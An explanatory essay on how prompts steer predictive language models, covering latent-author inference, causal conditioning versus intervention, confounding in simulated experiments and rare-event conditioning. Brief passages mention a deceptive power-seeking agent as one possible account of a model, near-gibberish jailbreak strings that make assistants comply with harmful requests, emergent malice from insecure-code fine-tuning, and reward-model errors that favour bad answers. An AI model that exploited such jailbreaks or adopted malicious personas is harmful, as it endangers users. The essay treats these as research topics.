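# Conditioning and intervening: eliciting capable behaviour from predictive models

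## Predictive models, prompts and the authors they imply

A predictive model is trained to assign probabilities to what comes next in a sequence. The large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents start out as predictive models of text. People steer such a model with a prompt, which is text for it to continue. A common way to ask for good work is to write a prompt that describes the author as an expert, in the hope that the model will continue with expert writing. The theory of conditioning and intervening is about when we can expect this to work.

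Suppose a prompt opens with "The following proof is by a brilliant and scrupulous mathematician", states a theorem, and stops after the word "Proof". A pure predictor should continue with whatever most probably follows such text in the kind of documents it was trained on. That might be an excellent proof, but mathematicians rarely introduce their own proofs this way. Novelists, cranks and people writing prompts for language models do. A proof in a novel may break off after two impressive lines, and a crank's proof will be confident and wrong. The person who wrote the prompt meant to set the author's skill directly, which causal theory calls an intervention and writes as do(x), but the model treats the sentence as an observation that something must have caused.

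### How prediction comes to involve an author

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) explain in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that nobody has to label the training data, because the right answer at each position is the token that came next in the original source. Given the sentence "The answer is a question", the model has to predict "answer" from "The", then "is" from "The answer", and so on. The log loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 6.9 if it was 0.001. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the total loss.

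To generate text, a program samples a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text. Ordinary next-token training doesn't involve this sampling, since every token in the context comes from the source document.

A base model is a language model with only this training. It has no particular tendency to follow the instructions in a prompt. Reynolds and McDonell gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a standard prompt for translating from French, and it sometimes produced another French sentence or a row of blanks, as if for a student to fill in. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow requests, usually on dialogues between a user and an assistant. A base model can also serve as a crude assistant if the prompt is laid out as a dialogue and the model completes the assistant's part.

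Guessing which author is writing improves a model's next prediction because the training text has many authors, even though log loss is not defined in terms of them. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model has to estimate what else a person with that belief would believe, even though the belief is false and very rare in the training data.

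### The formula

The latent author of a text is its unseen source, with a certain skill, knowledge and set of motives. If *a* ranges over the possible latent authors, the ideal prediction is an average over them:

P(next | prompt) = Σₐ P(*a* | prompt) × P(next | *a*, prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the weight on each author *a*, P(*a* | prompt), is proportional to P(*a*) × P(prompt | *a*), where P(*a*) is how common such authors are in the training text and P(prompt | *a*) is how likely such an author is to write this prompt.

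Suppose, to use invented numbers, that working mathematicians write 90% of the documents that contain proofs, and that novelists and cranks write the other 10%. Mathematicians open with the sentence of praise in one document in 10,000, and the others in one in 100. After that sentence, the probability that the author is a mathematician is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.001), or about 8%. If mathematicians' proofs are valid 95% of the time and the others' 20%, the praise lowers the chance of a valid proof from about 88% to about 26%. If the prompt also includes a first lemma that a mathematician is fifty times as likely to write as the others are, the probability that the author is a mathematician rises to about 82%. In this example the sample of good work helps and the praise hurts, though with other frequencies the praise could help too.

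In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) explain why training should lead to this average in particular. If the data come from a mixture of sources, any predictor's expected loss exceeds that of the mixture's own average by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two make the same predictions. So a sufficiently flexible network, trained all the way to the minimum, must predict as the formula does.

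"Latent author" is shorthand here for a person writing in a particular situation, together with the process that brought their text into the corpus. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model that represented only the writer would predict badly, because what people write depends on their surroundings, and what reaches the training set depends on how someone collected and filtered it.

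### Where the idea came from

Reynolds and McDonell stated the idea informally as early as February 2021. They described GPT-3 as resembling "a superposition of authors", whose output covers the ways any person might continue a prompt. They therefore advised writing prompts that are inconsistent with unwanted continuations as well as consistent with the desired one.

Their best-known example is a prompt that credits the translation to a "masterful French translator". They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. On the larger of two GPT-3 models, this prompt scored 32.9, against 18.7 for their reproduction of OpenAI's original prompt without examples. A plain prompt, with "French:" before the source text and "English:" before the space for the translation, scored 33.3. On the smaller model, the "masterful" prompt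 scored higher than the plain one, 26.5 to 23.5. Since GPT-3 often failed on the original prompt by not attempting a translation at all, most of the gain probably came from making the task clear rather than from describing the translator as masterful.

The formula appears in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. For example, GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" after a prompt stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Xie and colleagues average over latent "concepts", such as the typical pattern of a Wikipedia biography, in which a nationality follows a name. A list of such facts about different people is improbable under the training data. They proved that the model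 can still identify the right concept, because the weight of every wrong concept shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, provided that each example carries more information about the concept than the unusual format removes. The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the distribution contains the right concept. A concept in this sense is a kind of document, with no skill or motives.

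Andreas argues that people's beliefs and desires lead them to form intentions to communicate, and that these intentions produce text, so a model can predict the text better by inferring some of those beliefs, desires and intentions. He tested this on an artificial encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a set of propositions A, another believed a different set B, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles came from one author and had no byline. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on the articles and sampled new ones from it. Of these, 31% fitted an A-believer, 33% fitted a B-believer, and the rest fitted only the author who believed everything. A simple linear classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas started the network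 from the average internal state for A-articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

That result is clean, but it comes from a world with only three authors. For real models, Andreas drew on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A prompt that credited the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", with some unrelated truthful answers as examples, raised the share of true answers from roughly 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. The prompts revealed none of the answers, so something about the implied author mattered. The remaining 42% are harder to interpret, because the model may have simulated a less careful professor than the prompt described, or it may not have known the answers.

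*Simulators*, a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous janus, gave the idea its most influential form. It compares the model (the simulator) to a law of physics and the characters in its text (the simulacra) to things that evolve under that law. It also rejects the simple version of the latent-author picture, in which a prompt picks one agent from a fixed stock. Most prompts that people write never occurred in training, yet models continue them coherently, because language can combine familiar parts into new people and situations. The prompt also grows with each sampled token, so the implied author can shift. On this view, a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of competence, "bounded above but not below by the model's power".

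How far this recombination reaches is disputed. In the formula, an author whose prior weight is zero stays at zero whatever the prompt contains. Genewein and colleagues similarly conclude that, in the ideal case, a prompt can fully adapt a model to a single task that training covered, but that producing behaviour unlike anything in the training mixture may require changing the model's parameters. They add that, at the scale of the largest models, it is hard to say which behaviour is unlike anything in the mixture. A mathematician better than any who ever published might be an example, or might be a recombination of known mathematicians.

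Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the picture to instruction-tuned models in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and do not claim that the basic idea is original. In their account, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and further training refines one of them, the Assistant, by supplying evidence about what it is like. In their most telling example, models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also express malice in unrelated conversations. This broad malice does not appear if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, in which case essentially the same code is not evidence of a bad character.

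### Is there any such calculation in the network?

The main objection is that the network may not perform any Bayesian calculation. Nobody built in a list of authors or a prior over them. Hubinger and colleagues themselves begin by listing rival accounts of what a language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, an agent that minimises its own prediction error, and a deceptive agent seeking power. Any of these could produce similar text on familiar prompts but very different text on unusual ones.

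The usual reply is that the formula describes behaviour and leaves the mechanism open. The argument from log loss supports only this much, since a network at the minimum is nearly indistinguishable by its outputs from an explicit Bayesian predictor, however it produces them. Measurements of belief change inside models bear more directly on the mechanism. The reply is sound, but the claim about behaviour can still be tested, and the results so far are mixed.

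Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of the Bayesian view. Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a trial where their order is irrelevant. It can predict the next patient's result directly, or it can first invent results for some other patients and then predict. Averaged over many inventions, the two predictions should agree, since invented patients carry no information. In experiments on synthetic data with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they found settings in which the predictions disagreed. Short runs of invented data passed the test, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. That may be a little strong, since the test assumes that the model treats the order of the data as irrelevant, and order matters in most of the text these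 models learn from. Still, anyone who relies on the formula for exact probabilities in these models should expect errors.

Some prompts also seem to work without implying any author. Genewein and colleagues found that even an untrained network could predict well when given strings of numerical vectors, tuned for the purpose, in place of tokens. An untrained network has learned nothing about sources, so inference about them can't explain the effect. Marks and colleagues face a similar difficulty with strings of near-gibberish that get assistants to comply with harmful requests. They suggest that the strings exploit bugs in the model and corrupt its portrayal of the Assistant. That may be right, but an account is harder to refute if it can attribute exceptions to bugs.

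The latent-author picture is therefore best used as an approximation, good for predicting which way a prompt in ordinary language will push. It also helps with diagnosis. When a prompt promises a brilliant mathematician and a bad proof comes back, at least four different things may have gone wrong:

- The model may have inferred the wrong author, as when Reynolds and McDonell had GPT-3 complete a story about a machine that finds the best-qualified expert on AI alignment, and the name on the screen was Elon Musk.
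- Luck may have passed for skill, because a prompt that specifies a good result fits everyone who got such a result, including those who guessed.
- The model may have taken its own output as evidence: Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a model that guesses at random that "Maxwell" wrote a paper and then, with the name now in its context, continues as if that were established.
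- Or the inferred author was the right one and the model could not do that author's work, which is how Marks and colleagues explain assistants that miscount the letter r in "strawberry".

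## What causal theory says a prompt does

Observing a fact can justify different conclusions from bringing it about. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) gives the example of an espresso machine with a pressure gauge on its boiler. While the gauge works, a reading of zero is strong evidence that the boiler has no pressure. If someone breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the pressure doesn't change, and the reading is no longer evidence about the boiler.

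A causal graph represents each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. Here, a single arrow runs from the pressure to the reading. P(pressure | reading = 0) is what we should believe about the pressure when we see the needle at zero, and P(pressure | do(reading = 0)) is what we should believe when we have put the needle there ourselves. To work out the second, we delete every arrow into the variable we set and leave the rest of the graph alone. That removes the only arrow, so the answer is P(pressure), our belief before we looked at the needle. Arrows out of the variable we set stay, which is why lowering the pressure by letting out steam does move the needle. The do-calculus is a set of rules for working out the effects of interventions from data in which nobody intervened. Its inventor, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, dates it to 1995 in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*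 (2012).

An author's skill affects the words they write, but typing those words into a model doesn't make anyone more skilled, just as moving the needle on a boiler's pressure gauge by hand doesn't change the pressure in the boiler.

### Three forecasts from one prompt

Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025), in *A Tale of Two Structures*, draw a graph of this kind for text. A hidden context, C, has one arrow to the prefix (the opening of the text) and another to the continuation. A third arrow runs from the prefix to the continuation, because writers build on what is already on the page. If C is the latent author, the graph gives three different forecasts for the same words:

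P(continuation | prefix) = Σₐ P(*a* | prefix) × P(continuation | *a*, prefix)

P(continuation | do(prefix)) = Σₐ P(*a*) × P(continuation | *a*, prefix)

P(continuation | prefix, do(C = expert)) = P(continuation | expert, prefix)

The three differ only in how much weight they give each author. The first is the ideal prediction described earlier, in which the prompt is evidence about the author. The second corresponds to an experiment in which we pick an author at random from everyone in the training text, put the prefix on that person's page, and see how they continue. In the third, the author is certain to be an expert.

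The difference can be large. For the earlier invented example of a sentence praising a proof's author, the three forecasts are:

| | Weight on mathematicians | Chance of a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| The model sees the praise | 8% | 26% |
| Someone sets the praise | 90% | 88% |
| Someone sets the author to a mathematician | 100% | 95% |

Setting the sentence removes the harm it does as evidence, but only restores the ordinary mix of authors, as if the prompt had contained no praise. People who write such a sentence want the third row, where the author is set, and no wording can guarantee that. Changing the model's internal state while it runs is one candidate for setting the author directly.

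Alabdulmohsin and Steiner illustrate the first two forecasts with an imaginary world in which 75% of conversations are about the weather and the rest are about fairy tales. Every conversation opens in one of three equally common ways. The weather is the topic of 50% of conversations that open with "It is a sunny day", 85% of those that open with "It is a lovely sunny day", and 90% of those that open with "It is raining". A model trained on these conversations and prompted with "It is a sunny day" should produce a conversation about the weather half the time. If some outside force instead made every conversation open with those words, people would still talk about whatever they had intended to, so 75% of conversations would be about the weather. The share would be the same if the forced opening were "It is raining", since a forced opening carries no information about the topic.

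In their view, prompting corresponds to an interventional query, but a trained model returns a conditional probability. Their appendix treats the interventional reading as one of two possible readings of a prompt. They suggest that the mismatch between query and answer might help explain why generated text differs statistically from human text.

To study those differences, they generated over 240,000 articles with three models and measured how surprising each token was. From these measurements they calculated the Hölder exponent, which reflects how similar the pattern of surprise looks at different scales, and the Hurst exponent, which reflects how strongly distant parts of a text depend on each other. They compared seven kinds of prompt, ranging from a bare opening to keywords, summaries and long excerpts from the original article. More context did not steadily bring the text closer to human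 writing. By the Hölder exponent, articles written from a summary were less like human text than those written from unordered keywords or from excerpts.

These measurements barely test the view that prompts are interventional queries. Neither formula predicts that summaries should do worse than keywords. When a model continued the opening of a real article, its text was compared with the rest of that article, by the same author. The rest of the article is a sample from P(continuation | prefix), so a perfect conditional predictor would match it, and using the conditional can't explain the gap between model and human text. The larger base models came closer to the human values when sampled at their own probabilities, as one would expect if the gap came from imperfect prediction.

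### Why inference from the prompt is useful

Hubinger and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They treat a prompt as an observation, which works through what the model infers about its hidden causes. If we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can conclude that it was probably there yesterday. Similarly, a user can give a model a record of a researcher starting a project and ask for a record of the outcome a year later. To predict the second record, the model has to estimate what the researcher did in between, which neither record describes.

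A model that answered do(prefix) queries would lose much of this. Suppose that most authors in its training text write only English. Given a paragraph of French, the model would have to predict how one of these authors would continue after finding it on the page. It also couldn't learn a task from examples in the prompt the way Xie and colleagues describe, because their proof relies on the examples shifting the weights on possible tasks. Those weights would stay at the prior, so a hundred examples would identify the task no better than one.

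So Hubinger and colleagues seem right about what makes prompting work, but a prompt is also an intervention in one sense. Park and Zhou (2025), in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*, treat the language model as the causal system. With the model's parameters frozen, each prompt determines the probability of every possible output. One can then ask, for instance, how much more likely a politically progressive text is after a given prompt than on average over the prompts that people send. The user sets the input, and the text's author is not a variable in this causal graph.

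*Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) defends a similar position. It uses prompts to estimate how much particular mathematical concepts help a model solve a problem, and treats each prompt as an intervention on the concept. It argues by analogy with drug trials, where assigning a drug at random is an intervention regardless of how the drug works in the body. But it concedes that the answers under a prompt may not match those under an ideal intervention on the concept, and that a prompt may also activate related concepts directly.

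The two views concern different causal graphs. One graph describes the machine, where the user sets the prompt and the prompt causes the output. The other describes the world that produced the training text, where authors cause prompts. A well-trained model has learned the conditional probabilities of that world, so when a user intervenes on the machine by setting a prompt, the model infers facts about the world, including who would have written such a prompt. It makes the same kind of inference from tokens it has sampled itself, although no author wrote them.

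### Simulated experiments that change the subject

Researchers who use language models in place of human subjects have run into this difference. An experiment is meant to show the effect of setting a variable, so a model that treats the chosen value as an observation gives a measurably wrong answer.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to play a grocery shopper and decide whether to buy each of 40 products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. They put the same questions to about 1,000 people. Human demand fell as the price rose, but the model's demand first rose and then fell, even without the price of zero.

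Gui and Toubia also asked the model to fill in details that the prompt left open. When the stated price was higher, the model said that the shopper remembered paying more last time, that a competing product was more expensive, and that the expiry date was further off. These answers make sense if the shopper happened to find that price, since a very cheap carton may be an old one. They conclude that the prompt is ambiguous. It could mean "what does the customer do when the price is set to this?" or "what does the customer do when the price happens to be this?" These questions have different correct answers, so no model, however good, can get both right from one prompt.

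The proposed remedy is to tell the model that the price was random and what range it came from. This reduced the error by between 1% and over 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between the simulated and the human purchase probabilities fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still very large. The new prompt also changed the model's role from "a customer" to "an expert in predicting customer behavior", so the statement about random prices may not account for all of the improvement.

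Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe the general form of the problem in *The Illusion of Intervention*. Let L be the traits a prompt specifies for a simulated person, such as age and sex, X all of the person's traits, and A the treatment. Random assignment in a real experiment ensures that the same mix of people receives each treatment, so the weight on each kind of person is P(X | L). The model uses P(X | A, L) instead. Suppose two AI health coaches each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man. If one coach talks in technical terms about training, the model may simulate that coach's client as a serious athlete. If he then reports being more satisfied than the other coach's client, we can't tell whether the difference is due to the coaching or to his other traits.

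To detect such changes, Lin and colleagues asked the simulated people about things the treatment could not have altered, like their race and citizenship. In one setting, the simulated person discussed a book with an AI agent instructed to be either positive or negative about it, and then answered questions about themselves. The answers often differed substantially between the two conditions. Some models' demographic answers hardly changed here, but their answers about whether the person had already heard of the book did.

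The evidence for drift is fairly good, though its size is uncertain. Lin and colleagues' measure of difference comes out above zero by chance alone in small samples, and some of the questions concerned political opinions, which a leading statement could change in real people too. They attribute the drift to the models' ability to infer context. In line with this, their two smallest and oldest models showed little drift when discussing films, but one of them, Gemma-3-4B, drifted more than any other model in the survey setting.

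A prompt that describes the author as an expert may change the author's field, audience or reasons for writing as well as their skill.

### Confounding by difficulty, topic and venue

If every training document carried a true label of its author's expertise, and the user could set this label in the prompt, the model would condition on expertise itself. Its prediction could still differ from what an author would write if made an expert, because experts differ from other authors in more than skill.

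Kaddour and colleagues describe a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if the treatments work equally well, patients who get the expensive ones will have worse outcomes. The patient's initial health is a confounder, since it affects both the treatment and the result. The difficulty of a problem can also be a confounder, since it can affect both whether an expert works on the problem and whether the answer is right.

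As an example with invented numbers, suppose half the answers on a forum are to easy problems and half are to hard ones. Experts write 20% of the answers to easy problems and 80% of the answers to hard ones. On easy problems, experts are right 95% of the time and novices 80%. On hard problems, the figures are 60% and 20%. Overall, 67% of experts' answers are correct, compared with 68% of novices'. A model that learned these frequencies and was given only the label "expert" would correctly predict slightly less accurate answers than if it were given "novice".

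The arrows from difficulty to expertise and from difficulty to correctness form what causal theory calls a back-door path: a route between cause and outcome that starts with an arrow into the cause. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* gives two conditions for a set of variables to remove the distortion. The variables must block every back-door path, and none of them may be an effect of the cause under study. If difficulty meets both conditions, we can compare experts and novices separately at each type of problem, *t*, and then average over the types:

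P(correct | do(expert)) = Σₜ P(*t*) × P(correct | expert, *t*)

This gives 77.5% for experts and 50% for novices. Conditioning on the author and setting the author therefore give the same result when the model observes the author variable and every back-door path is blocked. Similarly, once the author is known, the prefix gives no further information about the author, and it makes no difference whether the model observes the prefix or someone sets it.

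In ordinary use, the prompt often states the problem, which blocks the path through difficulty. Given a hard problem, the label "expert" implies a success rate of 60% rather than 20%. Other paths stay open. Experts write mostly about specialised topics, so a prompt that leaves the topic vague may shift the subject along with the skill. They also publish in places with editors and referees. A model may learn that experts' published proofs are nearly always valid, but this is partly because referees rejected the invalid ones. No referee has checked a proof that the same expert writes in a chat message.

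Whether the confounding matters depends on the user's goal. Someone who only wants a good proof can exploit it by making the prompt look like a page from a refereed journal. It causes problems when the user mentions an expert but leaves out the journal format, or when an experimenter compares expert and novice labels without holding the problem fixed and concludes that the model has learned nothing about skill.

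One response is to write more of the confounders into the prompt. Lin and colleagues tried this with their simulated people, adding traits a few at a time. Questions closely related to the treatment and outcome tended to reduce the drift, though not in every model. General demographic details such as income and marital status at first increased it in some models. Gui and Toubia found a different problem. When they fixed the price of a competing product, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor, because mentioning the competitor had made it too important. Real shoppers are unlikely to be so strict. Unlike controlling for a variable in a statistical analysis, adding a detail to a prompt can change the behaviour being studied, because the model reacts to the new text.

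Another difficulty is that rewording a prompt can change the model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%, and the difference between the two rates is well within chance. Replacing "male" with "female" changes the text as well as the gender, so most of the effect could have come from the rewording. The same method did detect gender bias in another task, where models guessed people's occupations from their biographies. An experiment on expert prompts needs the same kind of comparison, with several phrasings of the plain prompt as well as the expert one.

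A program can also impose a causal graph from outside the model. In Bynum and Cho's *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (2024), a program has the model generate variables one at a time, showing it only the text of each variable's direct causes. In their toy example, the model generates the weather, then whether someone goes to the gym or runs outside, and then whether that person's marathon time improves. To intervene, the program overrides the choice between gym and run, and the model cannot revise the weather in response. For the sunny-day example, the program would choose the topic before the model saw the opening. The method controls which stated variables can influence which, but Bynum and Cho note that the model's training data remain a common cause of everything it generates. If the program chose an author this way, the model would still receive that choice as a description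 in words.

### Conditioning on a claim of expertise

Real prompts can't supply a true label of expertise, only what Hubinger and colleagues call an observation conditional, a condition on what the data would show rather than on what is true. Their example, taken from earlier work, is a camera watching a diamond in a vault. We can ask a model that predicts the camera's pictures to assume that the picture shows a diamond, but not that the diamond is there, because a thief might have taken it and put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera.

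For a language model, the "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world become training text. A prompt that includes the words "by a brilliant and scrupulous mathematician" supplies only text, so expertise can affect the prediction only if the model treats those words, or other features of the text, as signs of it.

Hubinger and colleagues would prefer to condition on an article appearing at nytimes.com than on text containing the words "New York Times", because the address is harder to fake. A developer could make this possible by training the model on documents together with their web addresses. They point out that the address is still only an observation, and someone could have faked or mislabelled it.

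How strongly an observation supports a fact depends on how much more often it occurs when the fact is true than when it is false. Suppose that one author in 1,000 has the skill that the user wants. If these authors are ten times as likely as others to write a certain phrase, the phrase raises the probability of such an author from 0.1% to about 1%. To reach 99%, they would have to be about 100,000 times as likely as others to write the prompt. A claim of expertise is much weaker evidence than that because anyone can type one, but several pages of correct and original mathematics might be strong enough.

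A model's inferences from a prompt also depend on what other information it has. Hubinger and colleagues describe a prompt in which Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there has been an earthquake. If the user only wanted a story in which he lives somewhere else, that inference adds an earthquake the user didn't ask for.

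## What an improbable context tells the model about its source

A prompt may report a rare event, such as an expert's solution to a famous problem. Rare-event conditioning means asking what is likely given such an improbable observation. The less probable the observation, the more the answer depends on who other than an expert could have written the text.

### One breakthrough in a million documents

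Suppose a model has learned how often each kind of document appears in a collection of 1,000,000. In this invented example, one document is a real breakthrough on an unsolved problem, 1,000 are crank papers, 100 are stories, and the rest are ordinary. Some of the documents open with a header that promises a complete solution by a leading expert.

| Source | Documents | Share with the header | Documents with the header | Share of all headed documents |
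|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real breakthrough | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| Crank papers | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 82.6% |
| Stories | 100 | 10% | 10 | 16.5% |
| Ordinary documents | 998,899 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The half document is an average over many such collections. The header is strong evidence, since it raises the probability of a real breakthrough more than 8,000-fold, from one in a million to one in 121. But the starting probability was so low that the result is still 0.8%. Given the header alone, a perfect predictor would continue the text the way a crank would about five times in six.

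Pasting the header onto a randomly chosen document would leave the chance that the document was the breakthrough at one in a million, whereas setting the author to the expert who made the breakthrough would make it certain. So the user benefits when the model treats the header as evidence, unlike in the earlier example of praise for a mathematician, but the chance of getting the breakthrough is still far lower than if the user could set the author.

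The odds against a real breakthrough are 60 to 0.5, or 120 to 1. For even odds, the rest of the prompt would have to be 120 times as likely in a real breakthrough paper as in the alternatives, and for 99%, about 12,000 times as likely. It also has to be evidence against every alternative. Suppose an added detail is 1,000 times less likely in a crank paper than in a real one, but just as likely in a story. This nearly rules out crank papers but not stories, so the probability of a real breakthrough rises only to 4.7%.

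A perfect predictor would still produce a real breakthrough about once in 121 samples. If a program can check the answers, as it can for formal proofs, the user can discard the rest. This works only if the model can do the expert's work and the user samples at the model's own probabilities. At temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most probable token, the model would probably write a crank paper every time.

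### Skill, luck and extreme results

Even a truthful report of a great result can be weak evidence of ability. Suppose an author's score on a task is the sum of skill and luck, which are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If the score is 4, the expected skill is 2, because skill and luck have the same distribution and so each accounts for half the score on average. If the author tries again, they have the same skill but new luck, so their expected score is 2. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. More generally, when skill and luck are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, the expected skill is the score multiplied by skill's share of the total variance.

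A user who wants an author with a skill of 4 would therefore have to ask for a score of 8. About one author in 32,000 has a skill of 4 or more, but only about one attempt in 130 million scores 8 or more. Because the user can only ask for a result, the prompt has to describe an event far rarer than the ability, which makes it more likely that the text comes from a crank or a novelist.

The problem is worse if luck can be extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the scores that developers use to train AI models. It treats each score as the sum of an answer's true value and an error, and examines how the expected true value changes as we condition on higher and higher scores. The theorems apply equally if we replace true value with skill and error with luck.

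A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *x*. Conditioning on an extreme score then tells us almost nothing about skill. More exactly, as the score grows, expected skill falls back to the average for the whole population, provided that:

- skill and luck are independent, and skill has a finite mean;
- luck is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: for large *x*, the chance that two independent draws of luck add up to more than *x* is about twice the chance that a single draw exceeds *x*;
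- skill has a sufficiently lighter tail, so that *t*ᵖ × P(skill > *t*) / P(luck > *t*) goes to zero for some *p* greater than 1.

Expected skill instead grows without limit if skill and luck are independent, skill has a finite mean and no upper bound, and P(luck > *t* + 1) / P(luck > *t*) goes to zero as *t* grows. Normally distributed luck meets the last condition. Neither theorem covers exponentially distributed luck, because the ratio stays constant.

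The next table gives the expected skill for three kinds of luck. Skill has the same normal distribution as before. Exponential luck exceeds *x* with probability e⁻ˣ and, for *x* above 1, power-law luck exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³.

| Score of at least | Normal luck | Exponential luck | Power-law luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.0 | 0.03 |

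With power-law luck, a user who asks for a better result gets a worse author.

The theorems assume that skill and luck are independent, which may not be true in practice. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which skill is normally distributed and only people within one standard deviation of average skill have any luck. Their luck is also normally distributed, but with a larger spread, so the highest scores come almost entirely from this group. As the score rises, expected skill approaches one standard deviation above average, not the average as Kwa and colleagues state, because the more skilled members of the group need less luck. Either way, a very high score is no longer evidence of exceptional skill. Something similar could happen with authors if mediocre ones take bigger gambles.

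How strongly success indicates skill depends on the subject. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a prompt about an investor who multiplied their money a thousandfold probably describes someone lucky. A correct proof is better evidence of skill, because a long valid proof is very unlikely to come from guessing. In models that play games, a win may be due more to chance than to good play.

It also comes up in training. Hubinger and colleagues regard reinforcement learning, with a penalty for departing from the base model, as a way of conditioning the model on high reward. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score a language model's answers. One gave roughly normally distributed rewards to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, which suggests that its errors are not heavy-tailed. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of quality, so conditioning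 on high reward could still favour bad answers.

### Why rare events usually happen in the least improbable way

A rule from large-deviations theory, the branch of probability that deals with very rare events, explains the pattern in the table. When a rare event happens, it usually happens in its least improbable way. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways it could happen. If these are all exponentially small, one is usually so much larger than the rest that it makes up nearly the whole sum.

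Ignoring constants, we can write the probability of each way of reaching a score as e^(−*k*), where a larger *k* means a lower probability. For normal skill *a* and normal luck *b*, *k* is *a*²/2 + *b*²/2. A score of 4 made up of equal parts skill and luck has a *k* of 4. A score of 4 from skill alone has a *k* of 8, which makes it e⁴, or about 55, times less likely. With exponential luck, *k* is *a*²/2 + *b*. Extra skill then raises *k* less than extra luck does until skill reaches 1, and more after that, which is why the middle column of the table stays at 1. Power-law luck raises *k* even more slowly, because a doubling of luck is only eight times less likely, however large it already is.

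If skill and luck are both heavy-tailed, a very high score usually comes from one extreme value and one ordinary value. When they have the same distribution, the expected skill is still half the score, but hardly any author with such a score has skill near that level. About half are brilliant and the rest are ordinary but lucky, so a model that sampled from this mixture would write as one or the other.

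The rule also applies to the choice between different kinds of source. Suppose someone reports at least 700 heads in 1,000 coin tosses. If the coin is certainly fair, the number of heads was probably barely over 700, since each further head makes the result less likely. But a fair coin gives 700 or more heads only about once in 10³⁷ such series. If even one coin in a million lands heads 70% of the time, this is almost certainly such a coin. Similarly, as a prompt describes better and better work, a different kind of source eventually becomes a more probable explanation than an even better human author.

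### Fiction, parody and other people's prompts

Hubinger and colleagues apply this reasoning to using a model for research, mainly on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Someone could begin a serious request with a title like "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", but that title would also suit an April Fools' Day post on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss alignment. Inconsistencies can also suggest fiction. If a video subtly violates the laws of physics, a model may infer that it comes from an animated film.

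They illustrate the problem with text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.5, sampled at temperature zero. Given the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was unfortunately no single solution, then gave general advice about defining an AI system's goals. When they added "ARC Technical Report" to the heading, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation.

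Hubinger and colleagues say the second text at least seems to be a real attempt, but note that they know only that it claims to solve the problem. The samples support even less. The new heading turned an essay into a report, but the passage they print describes what the solution will cover without giving any of it. There was one sample for each heading, from a model that had already been trained as an assistant. An earlier draft used a future date instead of the organisation's name, but they dropped that example when further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

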